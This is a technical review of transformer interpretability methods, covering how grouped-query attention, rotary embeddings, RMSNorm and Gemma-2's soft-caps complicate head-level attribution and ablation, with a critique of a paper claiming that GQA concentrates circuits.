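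In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compute feature-by-feature contributions to attention scores on individual prompts. They describe the method for ordinary attention and mention in a footnote that rotary embeddings make the linear map depend on position, but that the basic idea still applies. The extension is easy on a given prompt, because one can insert the rotation for the actual offset and the terms still sum to the score. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", and the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of a chosen set of heads stopped the model from repeating "Sally". Kamath and colleagues say that they ignored positional information here, and that it might matter if the text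 contained several such names and the model had to pick the latest.

Anthropic has also tried learning the query and key features directly. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained paired encoders on a head's queries and keys to reproduce its attention pattern, but had trouble matching it closely when each feature was a single direction. In a rotary model, the encoders could take these vectors either before or after rotation. Before rotation, they would have to learn the effect of distance separately. After rotation, the same content in a fast-rotating pair of dimensions points in a different direction at each position, so one feature could turn into many.

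Some recent methods go further and sort heads into types from their weights alone. Bento's takes the rotation into account. It measures how far the QK matrix moves away from its offset-0 version at offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length $L$:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} - W_{QK}^{(0)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(0)} \rVert_F^2}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, \dots\},\ \Delta \le L$$

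Induction heads should have a low $\rho$, since they match content at whatever distance it occurs. In four models from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and a standard induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads all fell within the lowest 7% of heads by $\rho$ in TinyLlama-1.1B, but only within the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B. $\rho$ is therefore useful for shortlisting induction heads. Bento calls a low value necessary but not sufficient for induction, but a correlation in four models can't establish that it is necessary. All four models lack attention biases. Pythia and Qwen2.5 would need an extended formula for $\rho$, while Gemma-2-2B fits the existing one.

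*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) tries to separate retrieval heads, which look up content far back in the text, from streaming heads, which mostly attend to the first tokens and the most recent ones. It computes the effective rank of one matrix per head from the matrix's singular values, which measures how many directions contribute substantially. Heads with a low effective rank are classified as retrieval heads. The others keep only the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens in memory, so misclassifying a retrieval head as a streaming head could remove information the model needs. If the matrix is the plain product of query and key weights, it describes attention at offset 0, although retrieval heads look far back. Recomputing the effective rank at offsets such as 100 and 1,000 would show whether the classification of any head changes.

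## What counts as one head when keys and values are shared?

When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory on long texts. Grouped-query attention (GQA) shrinks it by having the query heads in each group share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (2023), which introduced the scheme, presents it as a compromise between multi-head attention (MHA) and multi-query attention, in which all the query heads in a layer share one KV head. In Gemma-2-2B, GQA halves the cache from 4,096 numbers per token in each layer to 2,048.

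In GPT-2, "head 6 of layer 9" refers to four weight matrices that only that head uses. When keys and values are shared, the head still has its own query and output matrices, but it shares its key and value matrices with its neighbour.

### The QK and OV matrices of a group

With $r$ query heads per KV head, query head $h$ uses KV head $g = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$, counting both from zero. Its two matrices are

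$$W_{QK}^{(h)} = W_Q^{(h)\top} W_K^{(g)} \qquad\qquad W_{OV}^{(h)} = W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(g)}$$

In a rotary model, the rotation for the offset still goes between the query and key weights. Gemma-2-2B has 208 query heads and 104 KV heads across its 26 layers. It therefore has 208 different QK matrices and 208 different OV matrices, but they share only 104 sets of key and value weights.

The heads in a group match their queries against the same keys, but the queries differ, so one head can attend to names while the other attends to the previous token. Their values also come from the same subspace of the residual stream, which has 256 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. What they do with those values can differ because, as *TransMLA* (2025) writes out, each shared value passes through several output blocks, one per query head. For a group of two heads $a$ and $b$, the combined output at position $i$ is

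$$\sum_j \left( A^{(a)}_{ij} W_O^{(a)} + A^{(b)}_{ij} W_O^{(b)} \right) W_V^{(g)}\, x_j$$

If two heads that share keys and values attend to the same tokens with the same weights, they act as one head with output matrix $W_O^{(a)} + W_O^{(b)}$. If their attention differs, they are two heads that extract the same kind of information from different tokens.

Sharing also limits how much of the residual stream an attention layer can copy. The four value matrices in a Gemma-2-2B layer together read at most 1,024 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, and those in a Qwen2.5-7B layer read at most 512 of 3,584. With a separate value matrix for each of its 28 query heads, a Qwen2.5-7B layer could read all 3,584. GQA could therefore plausibly change which circuits a model learns.

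Direct logit attribution carries over unchanged to grouped-query attention (GQA). *PeekKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the KV cache, notes that the output of a GQA attention block is still an exact sum over query heads, so direct logit attribution in Qwen2.5 still gives one number per query head. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues produces duplicates when it measures the overlap between an earlier head's output and a later head's value input. This overlap is the same for every query head in the later group, so a plot of such links in Gemma-2-2B would show each one twice.

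### What each intervention touches

Pruning research gives a compact statement of the problem. *QK-Wanda* (2026), a method for deciding which query and key weights to delete, points out that deleting a query weight changes one query head, whereas deleting a key weight changes every product that involves that key head. The same holds for interventions on activations:

| Intervention | Query heads directly affected in Gemma-2-2B | In Qwen2.5-7B |
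|---|---|---|
| Zero or patch one head's output | 1 | 1 |
| Patch one head's query or attention pattern | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the keys of one KV head | 2 | 7 |
| Patch the values of one KV head | 2 | 7 |

Setting a KV head's values to zero at every position gives the same result as zeroing the outputs of all its query heads. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), a study of models with compressed caches, uses knockouts that replace the outputs of all query heads that read one KV head. In a layer with 16 query heads and 4 KV heads, each knockout replaces four vectors of 128 numbers. In a layer with 16 query heads and one KV head, it replaces the outputs of all 16.

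One can disable a single query head by intervening on its output or its query. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) replaced a head's query, before rotation, with its average over 50 trials in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They left the other heads' queries and the group's shared keys and values unchanged. This is milder than zeroing the head's output, because the head still attends somewhere and still produces an output.

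Published results don't always make clear whether an effect belongs to one query head or to a group that shares keys and values. *A Implies B* (2024) patches the queries, keys and values of attention heads separately to study how Gemma-2-9B solves short logic problems. For head 19.11 the query mattered, and since each head has its own query, that result is specific to head 19.11. For head 23.6 the value mattered, but Gemma-2-9B has two query heads per KV head, so heads 23.6 and 23.7 have the same values. One has to know whether the patch changed the values for both heads before crediting the effect to head 23.6.

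### Grouped and ungrouped keys in TransformerLens

TransformerLens stores key weights as `_W_K`, with one entry per KV head, and builds the more familiar `W_K`, with one entry per query head, by repeating each stored entry (*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py*, 2026). It handles value weights the same way. During a run, it computes one set of keys and values per KV head and copies them only when it calculates attention scores and outputs.

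This can break scripts written for GPT-2. The hooks `hook_k` and `hook_v`, where a script can read or replace the keys and values, have 4 entries per layer in Gemma-2-2B, while the hook for queries has 8. A loop meant to patch the values of head 3 instead patches the values shared by query heads 6 and 7, and it crashes only when it reaches head 4. Editing weights in place fails without an error. Each request for `W_V` returns a new copy, so setting one head's part of it to zero leaves the model unchanged, and the head wrongly appears to have no effect.

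TransformerLens's `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` option also computes the keys and values from the repeated weights. Each query head then has its own copy, so a path-patching script can change the values of head 6 without changing those of head 7. The option itself doesn't change the model's output, apart from possible rounding differences.

After the change, heads 6 and 7 have different values for the same token. In the unedited Gemma-2-2B, both values come from the same weights applied to the same vector, so they are equal on every prompt, whatever the weights are. An ungrouped edit therefore tests a model that is impossible with shared keys and values, and one can't save the edit in the original weight format.

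The experiment can still be useful. Path patching in GPT-2 also creates combinations of activations that never occur in an ordinary run, and researchers accept this because the method isolates one route through the model. An ungrouped patch similarly measures how much of a KV head's effect passes through one of its query heads. It does not measure the effect of removing the value from the model.

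Shared and ungrouped patches can give very different results. Suppose head 6 uses the value at "Mary" to raise the logit of "Mary" by 2, and head 7 uses the same value to lower it by 2. Zeroing the shared value leaves the logit unchanged, while the ungrouped patches change it by −2 for head 6 and +2 for head 7. If instead either head is enough for later layers, each ungrouped patch will have almost no effect and the shared patch will have a large one. It makes sense to run both and report them separately.

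The right unit is the single query head for claims about where attention goes or what gets written, and the KV head for claims about what information the layer takes from a token. Decisions about what to delete from the cache should also be made per KV head because, as *PeekKV* notes, deleting an entry saves memory only if every query head in the group can do without it.

### Do heads in the same group do the same job?

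In principle, the heads in a group can do unrelated things, since each has its own queries and output weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, offer some evidence on whether they do in practice. Their method, MAPS, passes the embedding of every token in the vocabulary through a head's OV matrix and on to the logits. It then checks the result against lists of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals. If the capital is among the head's top tokens for at least 15% of the countries, MAPS classifies the head as a country-to-capital head. A head that instead ranks the capitals at the bottom counts as suppressing the same relation.

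Elhelo and Geva applied this to 20 relations in six models, of which Llama-3.1 8B and 70B use GQA and the other four use MHA. In the Llama models, heads in the same group often carried out the same relations or their suppressive versions, which they call a side effect of the grouped structure. They base this on a map of the classified heads and give no rate, so it is hard to say how strong the tendency is. Comparing pairs of heads within a group to pairs from different groups in the same layer would measure it, and requires only the published weights.

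The classifications hold up fairly well. MAPS found 250 relation heads in GPT-2 xl, but only 5 when the trained matrices were replaced with random ones of the same mean and spread. In five other models, it found none among the random matrices. In Llama-3.1 8B, scores computed from the weights correlated with the heads' outputs on actual prompts, at 0.71 or more for most relations. Removing the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Removing relation heads often had smaller effects in Llama. MAPS leaves out the QK matrix, though, so two heads with the same relation might still apply it to different tokens.

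The suppressive pairs affect which intervention to choose. If one head in a group promotes a capital and another suppresses it, patching their shared value can hide both effects, as in the "Mary" example.

Similar heads within a group also cause a statistical problem. Interpretability papers often treat the heads of a model as a sample and correlate two properties across them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) does this for all 208 query heads of Gemma-2-2B, and finds a rank correlation of 0.45 between a head's induction score and how far the head departs from its average behavior. But 208 query heads with 104 sets of keys and values are not 208 independent observations. For an average over $n$ heads in groups of $r$, the usual correction is

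$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between heads in the same group. If $\rho$ is 0.5, Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads are worth about 139 independent ones. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 query heads in groups of seven, and these are worth only 196.

A correlation of 0.45 would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with 104 observations, but a correlation of 0.15 has a p-value of about 0.03 with 208 observations and 0.13 with 104. The simplest remedy is to resample or shuffle whole groups instead of single heads when computing confidence intervals. This still doesn't account for similarities between heads in the same layer beyond their shared keys and values.

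### Does GQA concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes a much stronger claim, that GQA concentrates circuits in one or a few heads while MHA spreads them over many. He argues that large models with GQA may therefore be easier to interpret than people expect. This would help interpretability research, since most recent open models use GQA.

He compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. For IOI, he used 500 sentences per model from a public dataset. For induction, he used 200 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair of tokens whose first token appears again at the end. For factual recall, he used a set of 493 simple facts, such as the capital of France. On each task he ranked the heads, ablated them one after another, and counted how many ablations it took to do 80% of the possible damage. He ran this count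 twice for the facts, once on all the facts a given model knew and once on those that all three models in its family knew.

| Model | Query / KV heads per layer | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 / 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 / 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 / 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 / 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
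| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 / 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 / 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

One ablation probably doesn't mean the same thing in both families, so the numbers may be less decisive than they look. Venkatesh ablates by zeroing values, and he says that ablating one KV head disrupts all the query heads that share it. His five most important IOI heads are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where query heads 6 to 11 share one KV head; heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B; and heads 1 to 5 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, all five heads belong to a single group, as one would expect if the list counted the same ablation five times.

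If we count query heads, the IOI row for Qwen2.5 becomes 7, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 1 and 1, so Pythia needs fewer heads, at 5, 2 and 3. Perhaps only one or two query heads in each group matter, but showing that would require ablating their outputs one at a time. Counting KV heads in both families doesn't support the original result either, because one KV head is 1.8% of all those in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while two are 0.5% of those in Pythia-1.4B.

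The induction counts are harder to reinterpret. If the six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B each targeted a different KV head, they disabled 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. If some targeted the same KV head, they disabled fewer than 42. The figure for Pythia-160M doesn't belong in the comparison, because that model did worse than random guessing on the task and so had no induction circuit to damage.

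Factual recall shows the biggest gap, and changing the unit can't close it, since 50 or 93 heads is far more than one group. The problem is that in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the decisive heads for both IOI and factual recall are in layer 0, and every later layer depends on that layer's output. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one KV head is half of layer 0's attention, so removing it may simply corrupt the input to the rest of the model. As a control on IOI, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network and found no damage, but this is little evidence about layer 0. A better control would measure the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation. If the model can no longer predict ordinary text, the ablation hasn't located a circuit for capitals.

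Qwen2.5-0.5B is an exception on IOI, since its decisive heads are in the last layer. For factual recall in this model, the paper gives the number of ablations needed to break recall as eight in one passage but as one in another passage and the table. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, above which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck. If one ablation is enough at 0.5B as well, the counts show no transition. The paper is also inconsistent about layer 0, where the text attributes a 97.2% drop in Qwen2.5-1.5B to one KV head and the table's caption attributes it to all the heads in the layer.

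The families also differ in much besides attention. Venkatesh concedes that training data, tokenizer and training recipe could all contribute, and normalization, biases and layer layout differ too. For factual recall, Pythia was given plain sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5 was given a question-and-answer format. Venkatesh also reports that Qwen2.5's important heads stay the same between the two sets of facts while Pythia's change, and takes this as a sign that GQA circuits are more stable. But Pythia's two sets differed far more to begin with, since the shared set contains only 84 of the 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B knows, compared with 230 of the 330 that Qwen2.5-7B knows.

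Studies of individual query heads have mixed results. Elhelo and Geva count 5 country-to-capital heads in Llama-3.1 8B and 26 in Pythia 6.9B, although both models have 1,024 heads. For mapping a word to its first letter, they count 15 and 13. Gema and colleagues looked for the heads that answer questions about a passage when the answer requires some inference. In Qwen3-8B, which uses GQA, averaging the queries of the top five heads lowered the score for matching the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.321, and it took 50 heads to bring the score to zero. This is a different task with a gentler ablation, but it shows that a GQA model can spread a function over dozens of query heads.

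On present evidence, the IOI result is probably an artifact of what was counted as one head, the induction result may or may not be, and the factual-recall result needs a control for general damage to the model. GQA may still concentrate circuits, since it limits how much of the residual stream a layer can copy.

### What a matched experiment needs

Venkatesh calls for models trained with and without GQA under otherwise equal conditions. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026) shows one way to run such a controlled comparison on a modest budget. All its models trained on the same number of tokens with the same tokenizer and recipe, and the main comparisons used three random seeds, paired across designs. The study compares GQA with recurrent alternatives and measures only how well the models predict text, so adapting it to Venkatesh's proposal would require an MHA version and some circuit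 analysis.

GQA models have fewer key and value weights than MHA models, so "otherwise equal" is ambiguous. One could train two MHA models, one with the extra weights and one with a smaller MLP to compensate. Starting from a single MHA model takes less compute. *GQA* converts such a model by averaging the key and value heads within each group. Training the original and converted versions further on the same data would give a pair with a common history, although the converted one might keep traces of circuits it learned under MHA.

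The ablations need matching too. Removing a KV head from the GQA model should be compared with removing as many heads from the same layer of the MHA model as there are query heads sharing that KV head. The comparison should then be repeated with single query heads in both models. Both models should get the same prompts, and each ablation's effect on ordinary text should be reported. The comparison also needs several seeds, because two MHA models that differ only in their seed might also need different numbers of ablations.

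### Latent attention and output gates

Some newer designs change the unit again. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, compresses each token into one short vector and computes every head's keys and values from it. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, write it as

$$c_j = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_D\, x_j) \qquad v_j^{(h)} = W_{UV}^{(h)} c_j \qquad k_j^{(h)} = \left[\, W_{UK}^{(h)} c_j \,;\; \mathrm{RoPE}(W_{KR}^{(h)} x_j) \,\right]$$

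Each head has its own value weights $W_{UV}^{(h)}$ again, so patching one head's values no longer creates a state that is impossible in the architecture. But patching the compressed vector $c_j$ affects all the heads in the layer, and no head can copy information that $W_D$ discards. The normalization also rescales the OV path by a factor that differs from token to token.

Each key has two parts, and the rotary embedding rotates only the second. The first part therefore gives a QK matrix that is the same at every offset, as the unrotated dimensions do in Pythia. In the 114-million-parameter model that S and colleagues trained, 48 of each head's 64 query and key dimensions are unrotated, the same share as in Pythia-160M.

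They found five induction heads in this model, all in layer 12 of 24, and suggest that the shared vector forces such heads into one layer. Their evidence is weak. They tested only one model, which they had fine-tuned on simple children's stories, and did not compare it with an MHA model trained on the same data. The five heads also had low induction scores, from 0.19 to 0.25.

Output gates change what a head writes after it has attended. The GQA layers in Kirouane's models have one gate per query head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. In simplified form,

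$$h(x)_i = \sigma(w_h^\top x_i) \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, x_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $w_h$ is a learned vector. A head can then attend entirely to "Mary" and write almost nothing, so its attention pattern is a weaker guide to its effect than in GPT-2. (This also gives a head a way to stay inactive without an attention sink.) Holding the attention weights fixed no longer makes the output linear in the input, because the gate depends on the input as well. Path patching needs the gate as a fourth receiver, next to the queries, keys and values.

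The gate is convenient for ablations because setting it to zero removes one query head without changing the shared keys and values. At other values, it only rescales the head's OV matrix, by an amount that depends on the attending token. A gate with a separate value for each of the head's dimensions would be harder to handle, because it would put a diagonal matrix between $W_O$ and $W_V$, and the OV matrix would then differ by more than scale from one attending token to another.

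## What do RMSNorm and Gemma-2's extra steps do to attribution?

Grouped-query attention does not affect direct logit attribution, but normalization does, because it divides the residual stream by a number that depends on everything in the stream, including the output of the head under study. GPT-2 already has this problem, and Gemma-2's second normalization and soft-caps add to it.

### Folding and centring

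For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and mean $\mu$, the two kinds of normalization are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\gamma$ holds the learned gains, $\beta$ is a learned bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

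The gains fold into the next weight matrix in the same way for both. Multiplying by $\gamma$ entry by entry is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, so if $n$ is the vector after the division and $W$ is the matrix that reads it,

$$W(\gamma \odot n) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\, n$$

Folding the normalization gains $\gamma$ into the next layer's weights $W$ replaces $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and sets the gains to one. LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ adds a constant $W\beta$, which goes into the next layer's bias. GPT-2 and Gemma-2 use the same weights for embedding and unembedding, but the final normalization's gains belong only in the unembedding, so the two matrices have to become separate copies before the fold.

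Centring the weights that write to the residual stream preserves the model's output under LayerNorm but not under RMSNorm. Take $x = (4, 1, 1)$, with mean 2, and set all gains to one. LayerNorm gives $(1.41, -0.71, -0.71)$. If an analyst centres the earlier weights so that they write $(2, -1, -1)$, LayerNorm gives the same result because it subtracts the mean anyway. RMSNorm turns the original vector into $(1.63, 0.41, 0.41)$ and the centred one into $(1.41, -0.71, -0.71)$, so the second and third entries change sign. Analysts of GPT-2 often also centre the matrices that read from the stream, which is harmless because LayerNorm's output has zero mean before the bias is added. RMSNorm doesn't remove the mean, so centring these matrices can change their output. According to the TransformerLens documentation, users should therefore switch off both bias folding and the centring of reading weights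 when they fold an RMSNorm.

The example also shows that LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to a centred vector. If we centre everything that writes to GPT-2's residual stream, we can replace each LayerNorm with an RMSNorm and get the same output. RMSNorm by itself therefore gives little reason to expect Qwen2.5 or Gemma-2 to have circuits that differ from GPT-2's. It only lets the model use one more direction of the residual stream, which has 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

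A correct fold can still look wrong in low precision. *Gemma 2*'s models, like most recent ones, usually run in bfloat16, where two algebraically equal calculations can round differently. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the normalization layers of a GPT-2-sized model with fixed maps and folds those into the weights. It reports a large initial mismatch caused by bfloat16 rounding. Repeating the fold in 64-bit arithmetic and comparing the results in 32-bit reduced the largest logit difference to at most 0.00007.

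### Gemma's gains and embeddings

In Gemma models, RMSNorm multiplies the normalized vector by a gain of $1 + w$, where $w$ is the stored weight. vLLM, a library for running language models, implements it this way and starts $w$ at zero, so an untrained layer has a gain of exactly one. Weight decay, a common training technique that pulls stored weights toward zero, would therefore pull the gains toward one.

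Folding in $w$ instead of $1 + w$ makes the analysis wrong without raising an error. If the stored value is 0.1, the correct gain is 1.1, so the mistake shrinks that dimension by a factor of 11. If the stored value is −0.2, the correct gain is 0.8, so the mistake reverses the dimension's sign.

Gemma also multiplies each token's embedding by the square root of the residual width before the first layer, a factor of exactly 48 for Gemma-2-2B. The unembedding uses the same weights without the factor. The scaling hardly affects the first attention layer, since its RMSNorm divides the scale out again, or a test that ranks tokens by passing their embeddings through an OV matrix. But using the embedding matrix as the initial residual stream makes the embedding 48 times too small relative to what the layers add, so its direct contribution to the logits will look negligible when it may not be.

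### One denominator for a whole attention layer

Gemma-2's post-norm, the RMSNorm after attention, acts on the summed output of all the heads in a layer. Write $o_i^{(h)}$ for the output of head $h$ at position $i$, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ for diagonal matrices with the gains $1 + w$ of the normalizations before and after attention. Then

$$o_i^{(h)} = \sum_j \frac{A^{(h)}_{ij}}{r(x_j)}\, W_{OV}^{(h)} G_1 x_j, \qquad a_i = \sum_h o_i^{(h)}, \qquad x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \frac{1}{r(a_i)}\, G_2\, a_i$$

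All the heads share the denominator $r(a_i)$. Suppose a layer has two heads, with outputs $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and gains of one. Their sum is $(3, 4)$, whose root mean square is 3.54, so the stream receives $(0.85, 0)$ from the first head and $(0, 1.13)$ from the second. If we remove the first head, the root mean square falls to 2.83, and the second head contributes $(0, 1.41)$, which is 25% more than before, although its output is still $(0, 4)$.

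How much the others grow depends on how the heads' outputs are arranged. If Gemma-2-2B's eight heads wrote equally long vectors at right angles to one another, removing one would raise the other seven by 7%. If all eight wrote the same vector, removing one would raise the others by 14%, and the layer's output would not change at all. An ablation would then suggest that no single head matters. (GPT-2's backup heads produce a similar result by a different route.)

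The post-norm also rescales an attention layer's summed head outputs to a root mean square of one before applying the gains, unless the sum is so small that $\varepsilon$ matters. In GPT-2, if every head in a layer contributes little at some token, the layer can write a vector close to zero. Gemma-2's post-norm would scale that vector up. The length of a head's raw output is therefore a poor measure of its importance in Gemma-2, and comparing raw lengths between layers or tokens can be misleading.

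The simplest repair is to run the model once, record the denominators, and treat them as constants. Each head's share of the layer's output is then

$$c_i^{(h)} = \frac{1}{r(a_i)}\, G_2 \sum_j \frac{A^{(h)}_{ij}}{r(x_j)}\, W_{OV}^{(h)} G_1 x_j$$

and the shares add up exactly to what the layer wrote. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, derive nearly the same expression for Gemma-2, split by attended token instead of by head, so that they can compare attribution scores across model families. Their formula prints both sets of gains in front of the sum. Since a gain is a separate number for each dimension, code has to apply $G_1$ before the value weights and $G_2$ after the output weights.

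The formula is also useful for studying weights. In place of the plain OV matrix, Gemma-2 has $G_2 W_{OV} G_1$, multiplied by a positive number that varies with the position and the attended token. This number doesn't change which tokens a head promotes most, so one can run a copying test on the matrix and ignore the denominators. But one can't fold $G_2$ into a neighbouring matrix in the model itself. Folding it backwards into $W_O$ would change the denominator $r(a_i)$, which the model computes before it applies the gains. Folding it forwards would also rescale everything else in the residual stream, because the attention output has already been added to the stream by then.

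To get a logit, one multiplies the share by the final normalization's gains $G_f$ and the unembedding, and divides by the root mean square of the final stream. For the IOI prompt, with unembedding vectors $u$ for the two names and $x^{\text{final}}$ for the stream at the last position, head $h$ contributes

$$\frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})^\top G_f\, c^{(h)}}{r(x^{\text{final}})}$$

to the logit difference before the soft-cap.

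Holding the denominators fixed ignores any effect a head has by changing them. In the two-head example, suppose the logit of "Mary" is the second coordinate. The first head's share is $(0.85, 0)$, so its attribution is zero. Yet removing the head raises the logit from 1.13 to 1.41, which means the head was lowering it.

The shares also become hard to interpret when heads cancel. With outputs $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0.1)$, the sum is $(0, 0.1)$ and its root mean square is 0.07. The fixed-denominator shares are $(42.4, 0)$ and $(-42.4, 1.41)$. They correctly sum to the layer's output of $(0, 1.41)$, but ranking heads by the size of their shares would put both far above any head in a layer without cancellation. Checking whether a high-ranking head in Gemma-2 has a partner in the same layer with nearly the opposite share would catch cases like this.

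### Soft-caps on scores and logits

A soft-cap squeezes a number $z$ into the range from $-c$ to $c$:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; c \tanh(z / c)$$

*Gemma 2*'s models cap attention scores with $c = 50$ and final logits with $c = 30$. The cap leaves small values almost unchanged and shrinks large ones. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a query scaling constant of 256 for Gemma-2-2B, so the model divides the query-key dot product by 16, the square root of 256, before capping it. A script that recomputes attention from queries and keys must also scale before capping.

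With a cap of 50, an attention score of 10 becomes 9.87, so the cap hardly matters for a head whose scores stay in that range. Scores of 40 and 30 become 33.2 and 26.9. Without the cap, the first token would get about 22,000 times as much attention as the second, and with it about 570 times. The tanh function always increases, so the cap can't change which token a head attends to most. One can still split the score before the cap into contributions from features or rotary frequency pairs, but a contribution no longer equals the change in the capped score when it is removed. Removing a feature worth 5 points lowers the capped score by 4.9 if the raw score was 10, but by only 3.0 if it was 40.

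The cap on the final logits distorts the logit difference, the usual measure of success on IOI. Suppose the raw logits are 20 for "Mary" and 15 for "John". The cap reduces them to 17.5 and 13.9, so their difference falls from 5 to about 3.6. Raw logits of 5 and 0 also differ by 5, but their difference after the cap is 4.95. The capped difference therefore depends on how high both logits are, and an ablation that lowers both raw logits equally can increase it.

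It makes sense to use the raw logits for attribution, because they are still a sum over components once the final RMSNorm denominator is fixed. Claims about the model's probabilities need the capped logits, since the probabilities are computed from those. Accuracy is the same either way, because the cap preserves the ranking. When comparing Gemma-2-2B's logit difference with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, one should say whether Gemma's was computed from raw or capped logits.

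Centring the unembedding, another common step in GPT-2 analysis, changes Gemma-2's predictions because of its logit cap. Centring subtracts the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, which lowers all the logits at a position by the same amount. TransformerLens offers this because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and centring removes effects that are the same for every token. But Gemma-2 caps the logits before the softmax, and shifting them all by a constant changes the differences between the capped logits. Suppose the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 20 and 15. After the cap, they differ by 3.6, so "Mary" is 37 times as likely as "John". If centring first lowers the logits to 10 and 5, the capped difference is 4.7 and "Mary" is 109 times as likely.

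This edit doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so checking the model's top prediction won't detect it. The edit is also unnecessary when measuring a raw logit difference, because subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the average vector.

### How wrong is direct logit attribution?

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures the error that the final LayerNorm causes in direct logit attribution in GPT-2. The paper compares a head's attribution with its true direct effect, which is the change in the logits after subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the last LayerNorm. Direct logit attribution instead keeps the LayerNorm denominator from the original run.

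They did this for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, looking at the logit of the correct next token. On average, the two numbers differed by 49% of the size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

They then removed LayerNorm from the model. Replacing $\sigma(x)$ with a constant turns a LayerNorm into a linear map, and they used the average value over many tokens. The model could not recover when all the LayerNorms were replaced at once, so they replaced one at a time, starting with those before the MLPs and ending with the final one, and trained briefly after each step until the model had recovered. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered text dataset, the cross-entropy loss ended up 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best version with LayerNorm. In the small model without LayerNorm, the attribution error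 was exactly zero. A control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms had an error of 58%, which shows that the extra training did not eliminate the error by itself.

An error of half the effect sounds very bad for a method that so much work on heads relies on. But Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, while the IOI experiments use a difference between two logits, and the error may be much smaller there. Suppose a token's logit is $z$, of which a head contributes $c$, and removing the head multiplies the scale of everything left by $k$. Ignoring constants from LayerNorm's bias, the direct effect is

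$$z - k(z - c) = c + (1 - k)(z - c)$$

Direct logit attribution gives only $c$, and its error grows with the part of the logit that comes from everywhere else. If $z = 15$, $c = 0.5$ and $k = 1.01$, the direct effect is 0.36 instead of 0.5. The same equation holds for a logit difference, so if the difference is 3.5 and the head again contributes 0.5, the direct effect is 0.47. The 1% change in scale reduces the effect on the single logit by nearly a third, but the effect on the difference by only 6%. The 49% therefore shouldn't be read as the error in an IOI analysis, which would need a separate measurement.

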